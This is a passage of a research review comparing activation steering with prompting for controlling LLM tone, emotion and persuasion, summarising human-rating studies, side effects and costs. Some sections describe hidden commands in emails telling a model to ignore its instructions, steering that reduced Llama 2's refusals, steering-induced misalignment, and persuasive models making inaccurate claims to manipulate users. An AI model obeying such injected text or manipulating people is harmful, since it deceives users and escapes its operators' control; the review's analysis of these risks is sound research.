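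Steering had little consistent effect. The researchers tried vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and another built from 36 pairs of texts with and without attempts at persuasion. They added the vectors at single layers and at every layer. In one of the larger increases with single-layer steering, the hallucination vector raised the rate of attempts to promote conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%. In several other categories, attempts became slightly less common.

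Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than the vectors. After training on factual arguments about harmless subjects, the model tried to promote conspiracy theories 59% of the time, up from 23%. After training on examples of an evil persona, it did so 70% of the time. The vectors may have been less effective because a vector can change a model's tone without making it take a side.

The measure could also have missed some of the effect, because it counted only attempts to persuade the user that a claim was true. If steering made the model argue forcefully against a claim, the score would not rise. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also tested only one model. Their result is compatible with El Baff and colleagues' study, where the prompt supplied the goal and the argument, and steering only had to influence the wording.

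Persuasion is easier to detect in a model's activations than to produce with a vector. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, on roughly 100 examples per category. One probe predicted whether a person had been persuaded, and another distinguished appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. In real conversations about giving to charity, the first probe was most accurate around the middle of the conversation, when people usually said whether they would donate.

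The results for strategy were less certain. The probe's overall distribution of strategies matched GPT-4.1-Nano's more closely than did the distribution from prompting Llama-3.2-3B, the probed model. But GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only moderately on which strategy a passage used (kappa = 0.33), so there was no reliable standard for judging the probe.

The probes might suggest directions for steering, but Jaipersaud and colleagues did not test this. In one conversation, a person refused to donate but ended with "Have a nice day!", and the probe's predicted probability of persuasion rose. A vector based on this probe might therefore make text friendlier instead of more persuasive. On AxBench, directions that detected a concept well were often poor at steering.

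### From persuasive language to changed minds

A text can sound persuasive without changing anyone's opinion. Pauli and colleagues measured how persuasive the language was, and El Baff and colleagues had human readers rate how convincing they found an argument. Neither study measured readers' opinions on the issue before and after reading. None of the steering experiments described here did either, so they don't show whether steering can make a text better at changing opinions.

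The evidence on prompting is much stronger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the model's persuasion.

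With the basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", models shifted opinions by 8.34 points on average. A prompt that emphasised facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. Moral reframing, which connects a position with the listener's values, was less persuasive than the basic prompt. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

These results suggest a limit to what changing style can achieve. The most effective prompt made models include more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. El Baff and colleagues' task rules out new claims because it requires the content to stay the same. Adapting the wording to readers' ideology is closer to moral reframing and personalisation, which had little effect in these experiments. The comparison is indirect, however, because one study rewrote arguments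 for Americans and the other used conversations with people in Britain.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% (2.94 points) more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, which implies that the message alone shifted opinions by about seven points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. A single rewritten argument can change people's opinions, but probably less than a model that can answer their objections.

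Facts alone may not be enough to persuade people, either. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people who discussed a topic with a model were on average 3.5 percentage points more likely to share its position than people who did not. The effect was large when the model was told to argue for one side, but there was no clear effect when it discussed the topic naturally. The paper calls the instructed models "steered", although the instructions were in the prompt. Readers of persuasion research therefore need to check whether "steering" means changing activations or writing a prompt.

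Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims were probably a side effect of the prompt rather than the reason it worked, because telling another model to invent information made that model less accurate but no more persuasive.

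### The risk of manipulation

A tool that makes an argument more acceptable without adding evidence can help people understand each other or help someone manipulate them. Argyle (2025) describes persuasion as essential to building coalitions in a democracy, but notes that people feared demagogues long before AI, both in ancient Greece and at the founding of the United States.

El Baff and colleagues defend their task as a way to reduce political polarisation, because an argument that reaches people with different views may bring the two sides closer. The model must not change what the argument supports, which protects the writer's meaning but does not protect readers from a misleading argument. In their ethics statement, they warn that a vector built from online debates could produce hurtful text or imitate real users, but they don't discuss manipulation directly.

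Pauli and colleagues compare their work to the study of rhetoric, which can serve good or bad purposes but also helps people recognise persuasive techniques. They argue that measuring persuasive language helps people limit it more than it helps them produce it. This argument supports a measuring tool well, but it gives less support to a method for writing persuasive text. They also warn that models may invent facts when told to make a text more persuasive.

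Chebrolu and colleagues acknowledge that steering a model towards empathy or politeness could also help people exploit others emotionally or build false trust on a large scale. They recommend auditing and limiting such systems before use, and they tested their own only on existing data. Jaipersaud and colleagues consider the risks of their probes small because the probes don't generate text, but they note that links between personality and persuasive strategy could help someone target particular kinds of people.

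Safeguards against misuse are harder to enforce on models whose weights are public. In El Baff and colleagues' experiment, steering reduced Llama 2's refusals, even though the vector was meant only to make arguments more effective. But steering isn't necessary for misuse. Hackenburg and colleagues made a Llama model with 8 billion weights about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by generating at least 12 replies at each turn and choosing the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

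Chang and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits some systems because of their manipulative effects, even if manipulation is not their purpose. Harmless training data made their model promote conspiracy theories, so they suggest that companies and policymakers consider requiring disclosure of such training and tests for unprompted persuasion.

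## Human ratings of steered emotional tone

In Konen and colleagues' experiment, classifiers detected the emotions that the vectors were meant to add. Diallo and colleagues, a team that included four of the same researchers, ran a larger study to test whether human readers notice such emotions too. They steered a model towards six emotions and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. They call this the first human evaluation of activation steering, although El Baff and colleagues' small panel had already rated some steered arguments.

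### What the readers rated

The model was an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Diallo and colleagues chose it because it responded better to steering than the standard version did in preliminary tests, so other models may be harder to steer. They computed a vector for each emotion from about 54,000 Reddit comments in the GoEmotions collection and added it at every layer. They tested steering strengths (λ) from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. Above 0.35, the text often became incoherent.

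The model received 19 writing tasks, such as describing a piece of art or writing a letter to one's parents. Ten native English speakers rated the texts for each task, after passing a short test on recognising emotions in writing. Each person read 48 texts in random order, one for every combination of emotion and strength. They rated how strongly each text conveyed each of the six emotions, and how comprehensible it was, on scales from 0 to 7.

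Six of the 48 texts were copies of the same unsteered answer. Their average scores for any one emotion differed by only about 0.2 points, so larger changes are unlikely to be noise.

### How much emotion they noticed

The table shows the average rating for the target emotion.

| Target emotion | λ = 0 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.30 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
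| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.68 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.63 | 3.83 |

Readers' ratings for these five emotions rose as λ increased, although those for sadness, anger and joy peaked at λ = 0.30 and then declined. The rating for the sixth emotion, surprise, fell from 1.47 to 1.18. A lack of examples doesn't explain this failure, because the collection contained 5,839 comments labelled as surprise and fewer than 900 each for disgust and fear. Surprise may depend more on what happens in a text than on its wording.

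The ratings rose unevenly as λ increased. Disgust gained 1.2 points between λ = 0 and λ = 0.15, then 2.6 points by λ = 0.25, and hardly changed after that. Anger was slightly lower at 0.15 than at 0.10. So λ, which Diallo and colleagues compare to a fader, has very little effect in some ranges and a large effect in others.

Strong steering also made the texts harder to understand. Unsteered texts scored between 5.8 and 5.9 for comprehensibility, and at λ = 0.15 the scores for disgust, fear and anger were still about 5.7. At λ = 0.35, they fell to 4.1 for fear and anger and to 2.8 for disgust, while the scores for joy and sadness fell much less.

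Diallo and colleagues recommend a λ of about 0.15 because it strengthens the emotion with almost no loss of clarity. This choice is cautious, because at that strength readers' ratings of disgust, fear and anger had risen by only about a third of their total gain, to about 2 out of 7. For fear, λ = 0.25 looks like a better compromise, with ratings of 4.0 for the emotion and 5.2 for comprehensibility. They also advise calibrating λ separately for each emotion. Their values apply only when steering every layer.

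### What the effect sizes measure

Diallo and colleagues report the size of each effect as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1:

partial eta squared = variation due to a factor / (variation due to that factor + unexplained variation)

If a factor accounts for 3 units of variation in the ratings and 7 units remain unexplained, the value is 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3. The researchers analysed the ratings of each emotion separately and calculated three effects.

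| Emotion rated | Target emotion | Steering strength | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Fear | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| Joy | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Anger | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| Sadness | 0.396 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| Surprise | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The figures in the paper's abstract, 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, measure how much the ratings of those emotions depended on which emotion the model was steered towards, averaged over all steering strengths. The effect of strength (λ) is much smaller, at 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear. The abstract gives the larger figures in a sentence about moderate steering strengths, which makes them look like the effect of increasing λ.

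However, the figures for strength are not a fair measure of steering either, because they average over all the texts, including those steered towards joy, in which disgust should not increase. The interaction comes closest to a fair measure because it tests whether the effect of λ depends on the target emotion.

### Where automatic scores match the readers

A small classifier trained to recognise emotions scored the same texts. For each emotion, Diallo and colleagues compared the classifier's average scores with the readers' average ratings at the eight steering strengths. The correlation was at least 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, but lower for joy (0.81), anger (0.76) and surprise (0.16), with a mean of 0.776 across the six emotions. The abstract describes this as agreement on quality, but the researchers calculated it from the emotion ratings.

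With only eight pairs of averages for each emotion, a high correlation shows that the classifier's scores and the readers' ratings rise together, but not that the classifier would judge a single text as a reader would. When the anger vector was applied, readers noticed both anger and disgust, and rated anger slightly higher. The classifier's score for anger rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its score for disgust rose from 0.2 to over 0.5, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that the vector mostly produced disgust.

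Readers also noticed emotions other than the target. Steering the model towards disgust raised their anger ratings from 1.0 to 3.1 at λ = 0.30. The classifier's scores for non-target emotions mostly stayed flat or fell. Part of this difference comes from the scales, because the classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the emotions, while a reader can rate several emotions highly.

Readers often disagreed with each other. For the five emotions that responded to steering, the reliability of one reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reliability of ten readers' average rating was between 0.71 and 0.87. The vectors' effect is therefore predictable for an audience but less so for any one person.

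### A change of tone or a change of story

Steering changes the facts in Diallo and colleagues' sample texts, although they compare style to a filter that changes only the phrasing. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about spaghetti, board games and *The Cosby Show*. With the anger vector at λ = 0.2, the model wrote about parents who could not afford a washing machine and children who had to wear the same clothes every day. The prose is fairly calm, and most of the anger comes from the family's poverty. The readers rated the emotion in the whole text, so their ratings don't distinguish angry phrasing from upsetting events.

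The tasks themselves may also invite emotion, since a letter to one's parents leaves more room for it than a comparison of coffee and tea. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes reducing this problem by giving the model a prompt with no meaningful content, so any emotion readers notice should come from the steering.

Diallo and colleagues never prompted the model to express an emotion, which is the study's most important omission for a comparison with prompting. They compared all the steered texts with unsteered answers to the same neutral tasks. The study provides good evidence that readers notice steering, but none that it works better than asking for an angry or joyful text.

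### Readers compare steering with prompting

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Five readers each saw 200 pairs of texts produced by different methods and chose which text in each pair expressed the target emotion more strongly and which was more fluent. Few-shot prompting won most often on emotion. Steering two middle layers came second, ahead of steering every layer and two kinds of fine-tuning.

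The five readers were the researchers themselves, so their ratings are weaker evidence than outsiders' ratings would be. They agreed moderately well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their ratings differed less between the methods than GPT-4o's scores did. The table shows GPT-4o's scores for texts by Llama 3.1 8B, where both prompts called for strong emotion.

| Method | Target emotion recognised | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
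|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Few-shot prompt | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at two layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Vector at every layer, moderate λ | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector at every layer, high λ | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Steering beat the few-shot prompt only at a strength that ruined the text. At moderate strengths, it did slightly worse than a prompt without examples. Banayeeanzade and colleagues got the best balance between emotion and quality by steering a few middle layers, so Diallo and colleagues, who steered every layer, might have kept their text more comprehensible by steering fewer.

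Steering did control intensity better than prompting. When the five readers compared texts made with the same method at three strengths, a higher λ consistently produced more emotion. Few-shot prompts with words for low, high and very high intensity were less reliable. But the researchers had not calibrated these words for the model. Zhou and colleagues did calibrate theirs, and in their experiment prompting controlled anger and happiness more accurately than steering.

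### Warmth in longer conversations

People may respond differently to a style after longer exposure to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a vector that made Llama 3.1 70B's replies warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal when the vector's multiplier, λ, was negative. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations on scales such as cold to warm and robot-like to human-like. Their ratings rose steadily with λ, and coherence did not fall significantly for λ between −1 and 1.

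In the main trial, 2,028 people were assigned to one of five steering strengths for a month of weekday conversations. They found the model most engaging at λ = 0.5, and less so at 1. In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. They did not rate the warm versions as more helpful. A single session of ratings, like the one in Diallo and colleagues' study, cannot show whether people will tire of a style.

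Kirk and colleagues also compared steering with prompting, but used an LLM judge instead of human raters. Each unit of λ raised the score for relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, while equivalent steps in a prompt raised it by 0.78 points for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The steered and prompted texts came from different models, so the difference may be due partly to the models.

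Steering can also improve human ratings of dialogue on qualities other than emotion. In a study by Chebrolu and colleagues, three annotators scored responses from 1 to 5, and steering raised ratings of both emotional quality and naturalness by 1.12 points over an unsteered model. Some conditions included as few as ten responses.

### Writers with a slider

Writers, unlike outside readers, can judge how much work it takes to get the text they want. In *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), 16 people revised short texts with Qwen3.5-4B in two ways, by typing instructions and by moving sliders that controlled steering vectors.

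The software found the vectors by generating 30 answers to the writer's prompt and applying PCA to their activations, which gave up to three directions. A second model compared the texts at the two ends of each direction and named the corresponding slider, for example, "Formality" or "Urgency".

| Measure | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (median, 1–7) | 6 | 2 |
| Average time per text | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
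| Success, in the writer's view (median, 1–7) | 6 | 6 |
| Would rather use it for own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

Sliders made revision faster and easier, but the writers did not feel the results were better. Those who preferred typing valued the freedom to explain exactly what they wanted. They were also unsure whether a slider changed only what its label described, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. No independent readers rated the finished texts, so the study measures the experience of writing but does not show which method produced better prose.

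*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 14 people who asked for gift ideas, recipes and travel tips. Steered answers matched users' stated preferences more closely than prompted ones (a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.11), but users were not significantly more satisfied with them. The preferences concerned content, such as cheap or luxurious gifts, so the results are weak evidence about style.

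The sliders in Mallavarapu and Gu's study also helped writers discover what they wanted. Fifteen of the 16 said they would not have thought of these changes if they had been writing a prompt. One of them wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable but could not find the word until they saw a slider called "Dissonance".

This benefit may not require steering. Eight other people found 81% of the slider names useful, compared with 84% of suggestions from GPT-5.6, although the useful slider names were more often unexpected. An ordinary chatbot could offer such a list and turn the writer's choice into a prompt, but Mallavarapu and Gu did not test this.

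## Side effects, access and cost in practical use

*When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared steered and unsteered answers feature by feature and found unintended changes in almost every comparison. This supports the concern of Mallavarapu and Gu's writers, who wondered what else their sliders changed.

### What else changes in a steered text

Adarsh and colleagues steered three chat models with 8 or 9 billion weights, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The 11 targets were behaviours such as seeking wealth or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. None was a writing style, so the researchers could treat changes in style as side effects.

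To decide what to measure, the researchers gave an LLM judge 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers to the same questions and had it name the differences. One person merged the resulting 1,028 overlapping labels into 26 features, and the judge then scored each text 0, 1 or 2 for every feature. A person also scored 120 pairs, and the researchers dropped the 11 features on which the person and the judge agreed poorly. Agreement on most of the remaining 15 was only moderate (average kappa 0.48).

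Steering produced a statistically significant shift in 424 of 495 tests (86%), one for each combination of three models, 11 behaviours and 15 features. It reliably made text less clear. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the tests of that feature, more contradictory in 91% and more repetitive in 61%. The effect on register depended on the model and the target. Formality fell in 46% of tests and rose in 30%, and the use of specialist vocabulary also rose in some cases and fell in others.

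Perplexity would not have detected most of these problems. Its correlation with the judge's scores never exceeded 0.38, so a steered text can score as fluent on perplexity and still contradict itself.

### Correcting a shift with a second vector

If steering makes a text less formal, a second vector for formality might correct this. Adarsh and colleagues tried this approach with six features. For most of them, they computed the second vector as the difference in means between unsteered texts that the judge had scored 2 and those it had scored 0. They then added or subtracted this vector while still applying the first.

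The correction returned the feature to its original score in 78% of cases, and the model kept its preference for the steered behaviour in about 93%. Removing a feature that steering had introduced worked more often (83%) than restoring one that had disappeared (74%). Repetition was the hardest feature to correct, with a success rate of 48%. When the correction added formality back to Qwen's answers, the model kept the steered behaviour in only 61% of cases.

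These rates are probably higher than a user would get. The researchers corrected only texts that had moved from one end of the scale to the other, and they strengthened the correction until the judge's score returned to its original value. Someone who has only the steered text doesn't know the original score or when to stop. The researchers also read 484 successful corrections and found a defect in about a quarter of them, most often repetition.

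### Predicting side effects before steering

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering towards one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours and three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. Most changes were small, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007.

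Whatever else they did, the vectors tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. A vector for a thorough or helpful style may therefore work partly by making the model write more.

The similarity in direction between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, partly because the effects are not symmetrical. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model express uncertainty more often, but steering it to express uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it cannot predict opposite effects. Ong and colleagues got better results by estimating how a vector's effect would spread through later layers. In 68% to 78% of cases, they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would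 be an increase or a decrease, without steering the model.

### Prompts have side effects too

Prompting for one style can also change other aspects of the text. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 common style requests on eight models, keeping the answers at about the same length. In everyday conversation, six of the eight models sounded less professional when the prompt asked them to be friendly. Their friendly answers contained reassurance, good wishes and words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", which make a text both warmer and less businesslike.

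Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost quality. One method prompted for both qualities, as in "Please be friendly but professional". Another kept the prompt for friendliness and added a steering vector for professionalism. They measured each quality by how often a judge preferred the styled answer to a neutral one.

| Correction | Change in the lost quality | Change in the requested quality |
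|---|---|---|
| Wording | +28.5 points | −13.5 points |
| Steering vector | +19.2 points | −21.9 points |

The prompt wording restored more and had smaller side effects. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the first row includes two closed models that could only be prompted, but it gives no reason to expect a steering vector to have smaller side effects than a prompt.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a wider test, which compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. The methods included Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific steering, which beats prompting on AxBench. It again expressed the target concept more strongly than the prompt did, but it also did more damage. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than the prompt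 also had larger side effects overall. A user who needs a very strong effect might still accept them.

Yang and colleagues also asked the questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its improvement over the unsteered model, token-specific steering kept 92%, and difference-in-means steering kept 46%. With difference-in-means steering, the answers expressed the concept about as well as in English but were much less relevant and fluent.

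### Vectors that work on some inputs and reverse on others

Steering can also make many answers worse even when the average score improves. Suppose a vector moves 55 out of 100 answers two points towards the target style and the other 45 one point away from it. The average still rises by 0.65 points.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors for 40 behaviours on two chat models, using multiple-choice questions, and measured the effect on each question separately. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the wanted answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

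Multiple-choice tests are weak evidence about prose, and the effect of a style vector may reverse less often. But style experiments that report only averages can't rule out reversals. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the behaviours that were easier to steer also had vectors that settled on a stable direction after fewer examples. A user can therefore easily check a vector by computing it several times from different subsets of the texts. If the results point in different directions, the vector is less likely to work well.

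Some vectors have more serious side effects. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that certain vectors built from a narrow set of unsafe examples made models misbehave on unrelated subjects too. These were not style vectors, but the result is a reason to test a vector on more than its target.

### "Be funny" in an automatic tool

Most users would not want to build steering vectors themselves. Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a short request such as "be funny", generates examples with and without that quality, and chooses sparse autoencoder features and strengths to match. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared Auto Steer with putting the same request in the prompt. They used 14 requests, mostly about style, and had two Llama models reason through 171 exam questions.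 An LLM judge scored each answer out of 5 for fit to the request and out of 5 for coherence.

| Model and method | Fit to request | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
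| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

Models followed the requests better with Auto Steer than with prompting, but Auto Steer badly damaged their answers. When it steered the small model towards humour, accuracy on exam questions fell to 32% and coherence to 1.4. Prompting for humour did not lower accuracy.

On the larger model, however, the prompt preserved the answers partly because it changed very little. It raised their fit to the request by only 0.02 points. A more forceful prompt might have had a stronger effect, but Sprejer and colleagues did not test one.

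### What people learned from building public tools

A usable steering strength can be hard to find. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), David Louapre of the AI company Hugging Face describes steering Llama 3.1 8B towards the Eiffel Tower. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but steering had no obvious effect when he asked for business ideas. At 11, the business ideas included the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive nonsense. No single strength suited both prompts. Even after he improved the method, a plain instruction in the system prompt worked better.

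The other account, Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*, describes a website where visitors choose a concept and chat with a model steered towards it. The company first used Qwen 2.5 7B, which sometimes switched to Chinese in the middle of an English answer when steered hard. The company then moved to Gemma 3 27B, for which the old settings were far too strong.

To find better settings, the developers tried eight choices of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts, which produced 1,280 texts. Adding the vector at five well-spaced layers produced no unusable texts, even at the highest strength, 0.75. Adding it at all 38 candidate layers made 73% of texts unusable at a strength of 0.35. The effect of a given strength also depended on the concept, because some vectors are longer than others. A strength that was too high for "marine biology" hardly affected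 answers steered towards "absurdism".

Both accounts concern topics, and a style may have a wider usable range. Like the laboratory results, they still indicate that a user needs to recalibrate λ for each target, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* describes systematic guidance on choosing λ as limited. Choosing the layer may take less work, since Tan and colleagues found that the best layer within one model was much the same for many behaviours.

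Finding a good prompt also takes trial and error. Zhou and colleagues, for example, calibrated their phrases for different degrees of formality. But a person can judge a new wording by reading a few answers, and a poor wording usually makes the answers dull rather than incoherent.

### Who can steer a model

With this experiment, Louapre tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude, the best-known public demonstration of steering. In May 2024, the AI company Anthropic let people chat with a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge. When Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (*Golden Gate Claude*).

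Users could switch this model on but could not steer it towards a style of their own choosing, and Anthropic closed the demonstration after 24 hours. Anthropic has also steered its closed models for research. One such study identified directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic did not release the code. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* therefore had to repeat the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

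Anthropic's published results suggest caution about giving customers such a control. According to Sprejer and colleagues, a company study of Claude 3 Sonnet found that steering had unpredictable effects beyond its target and made text less coherent at extreme strengths. This doesn't show why the demonstration ended or whether Anthropic will ever sell steering as a feature. A provider could keep its weights secret and still let customers choose from a menu of tested vectors, so the obstacle is not purely technical.

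Neuronpedia, a website for research on model internals, lets people steer several open models in a browser without running a model themselves.

### What each method costs to run

A few-shot prompt takes up context space and computing time in every request. Three abstracts of about 250 tokens each add 750 tokens, or 750 million over a million requests. Popp and colleagues' manual steering vectors for an author contain 7,680 numbers in total, however many texts went into them, and adding them to the model's activations takes almost no time. Steering saves less when many requests share the same examples, because software can process them once and store the result.

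The hardware needed for steering can be expensive. Ramp Labs could not justify keeping its processors running for an experimental site. Loading the 27-billion-parameter model took one to two minutes, until the company found a way to restore a saved copy from memory in 5 to 12 seconds. When someone prompts a hosted model, the provider manages the hardware.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, steering with the difference in means reached much of its full effect with only a few examples, but that effect was weak. Token-specific steering was much stronger but needed more of the 144 examples to approach its full effect.

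Checking for side effects can take far more work than building the vector. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 texts for each model, and Adarsh and colleagues used about 500 hours of processor time. A company with one vector and one purpose would need much less testing, but it would have to repeat its checks whenever it changed the model.

### Instructions hidden in the input

Web pages and emails that a model summarises may contain commands, such as a line telling it to ignore its instructions and write like a pirate. The model may follow such a command instead of the style prompt, because both are text. A document cannot overwrite a steering vector, because the vector is not part of the text.

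A steering vector can override a user's explicit instructions. In a conversation with Golden Gate Claude reproduced in AI Weirdness' *Get working on your April Fools Eiffel Tower*, a user asked for a pancake recipe and told the model not to mention bridges. The model agreed to help and immediately recommended the view from the Golden Gate Bridge. This persistence is a fault when a user has a good reason to change the style.

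More systematic evidence is mixed. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the steered behaviour, the vectors usually still worked, but less well on average, and they failed for some behaviours. Hidden commands remain in a steered model's input, so it can still follow them. Steering may also weaken other defences. El Baff and colleagues' vector, for example, reduced Llama 2's refusals. None of these tests used a hidden command about style, so a vector's advantage against such commands is plausible but unmeasured.

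### A scorecard for methods of adaptation

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering is a way of adapting a model, like prompting and fine-tuning, and that researchers should judge all three by the same criteria. They propose eight criteria and use published results to rate each method. The table gives their ratings for prompting and for steering with a difference between activations.

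| Criterion | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on similar inputs | Mixed | Good |
| Generalisation to new settings | Mixed | Mixed |
| Specificity (few side effects) | Mixed | Good |
| Low computing cost | Good | Good |
| Little data needed | Good | Good |
| Easy to combine | Good | Mixed |
| Easy to use | Good | Mixed |
| Easy to undo | Good | Good |

Steering's ratings for reliability and specificity look too generous, and "mixed" would be fairer for both. For reliability, Ostermann and colleagues cite stable results on inputs like those used to build the vector, but Tan and colleagues found reversals on such inputs. The specificity rating rests partly on a study in which scores on a general-knowledge test fell by only 2% to 4%. Such a test cannot detect the ambiguity and contradiction that Adarsh and colleagues measured, and Sprejer and colleagues found much larger losses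 with a different kind of steering.

Ostermann and colleagues may rate prompting too highly for combining requests. When Scalena and colleagues prompted for informal text in another language, the output was mostly in the right language but not informal, while combining two steering vectors produced both. In Cho and colleagues' tests, adding a second quality to the prompt weakened the first. Ostermann and colleagues' ratings for ease of use fit the evidence better. They note that steering still relies on custom software and manual tuning, and they call their assessments "indicative rather than definitive".

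### Whether the results apply to larger models

Most comparisons of steering and prompting use open models with fewer than 15 billion weights. In 2026, though, Cho and colleagues steered a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights, and Sprejer and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion.

Larger models seem to tolerate steering better. Compared with prompting, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the small Llama model and by 13.5 on the large one. Braun and colleagues also found that larger models withstood stronger steering when writing summaries. Ramp Labs' 27-billion-parameter model was steadier than its 7-billion-parameter one, although the two came from different model families.

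Larger models may also be harder to steer. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), the same kind of vector had less effect as the model grew, possibly because more calculations follow the change. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, when steered off topic, sometimes broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering continued. This happened in only 3.8% of cases, and less often in smaller models. A mild change of style might not trigger this self-correction, since an answer made more formal, for example, is still on topic.

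A larger model might therefore need a higher λ but also tolerate it, and the evidence does not show which effect matters more. Prompting also improves with model size, as it did on AxBench, so steering would have to improve faster to catch up.

The strongest models are closed, and users can reach them only through text. Cho and colleagues, for example, could prompt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but could not steer them. Most experiments compare a steered model with the same model prompted, but writers often have to choose between steering an open model and prompting a stronger closed one. A steering vector that beats a prompt on the open model could still do worse than a prompt on the closed model.
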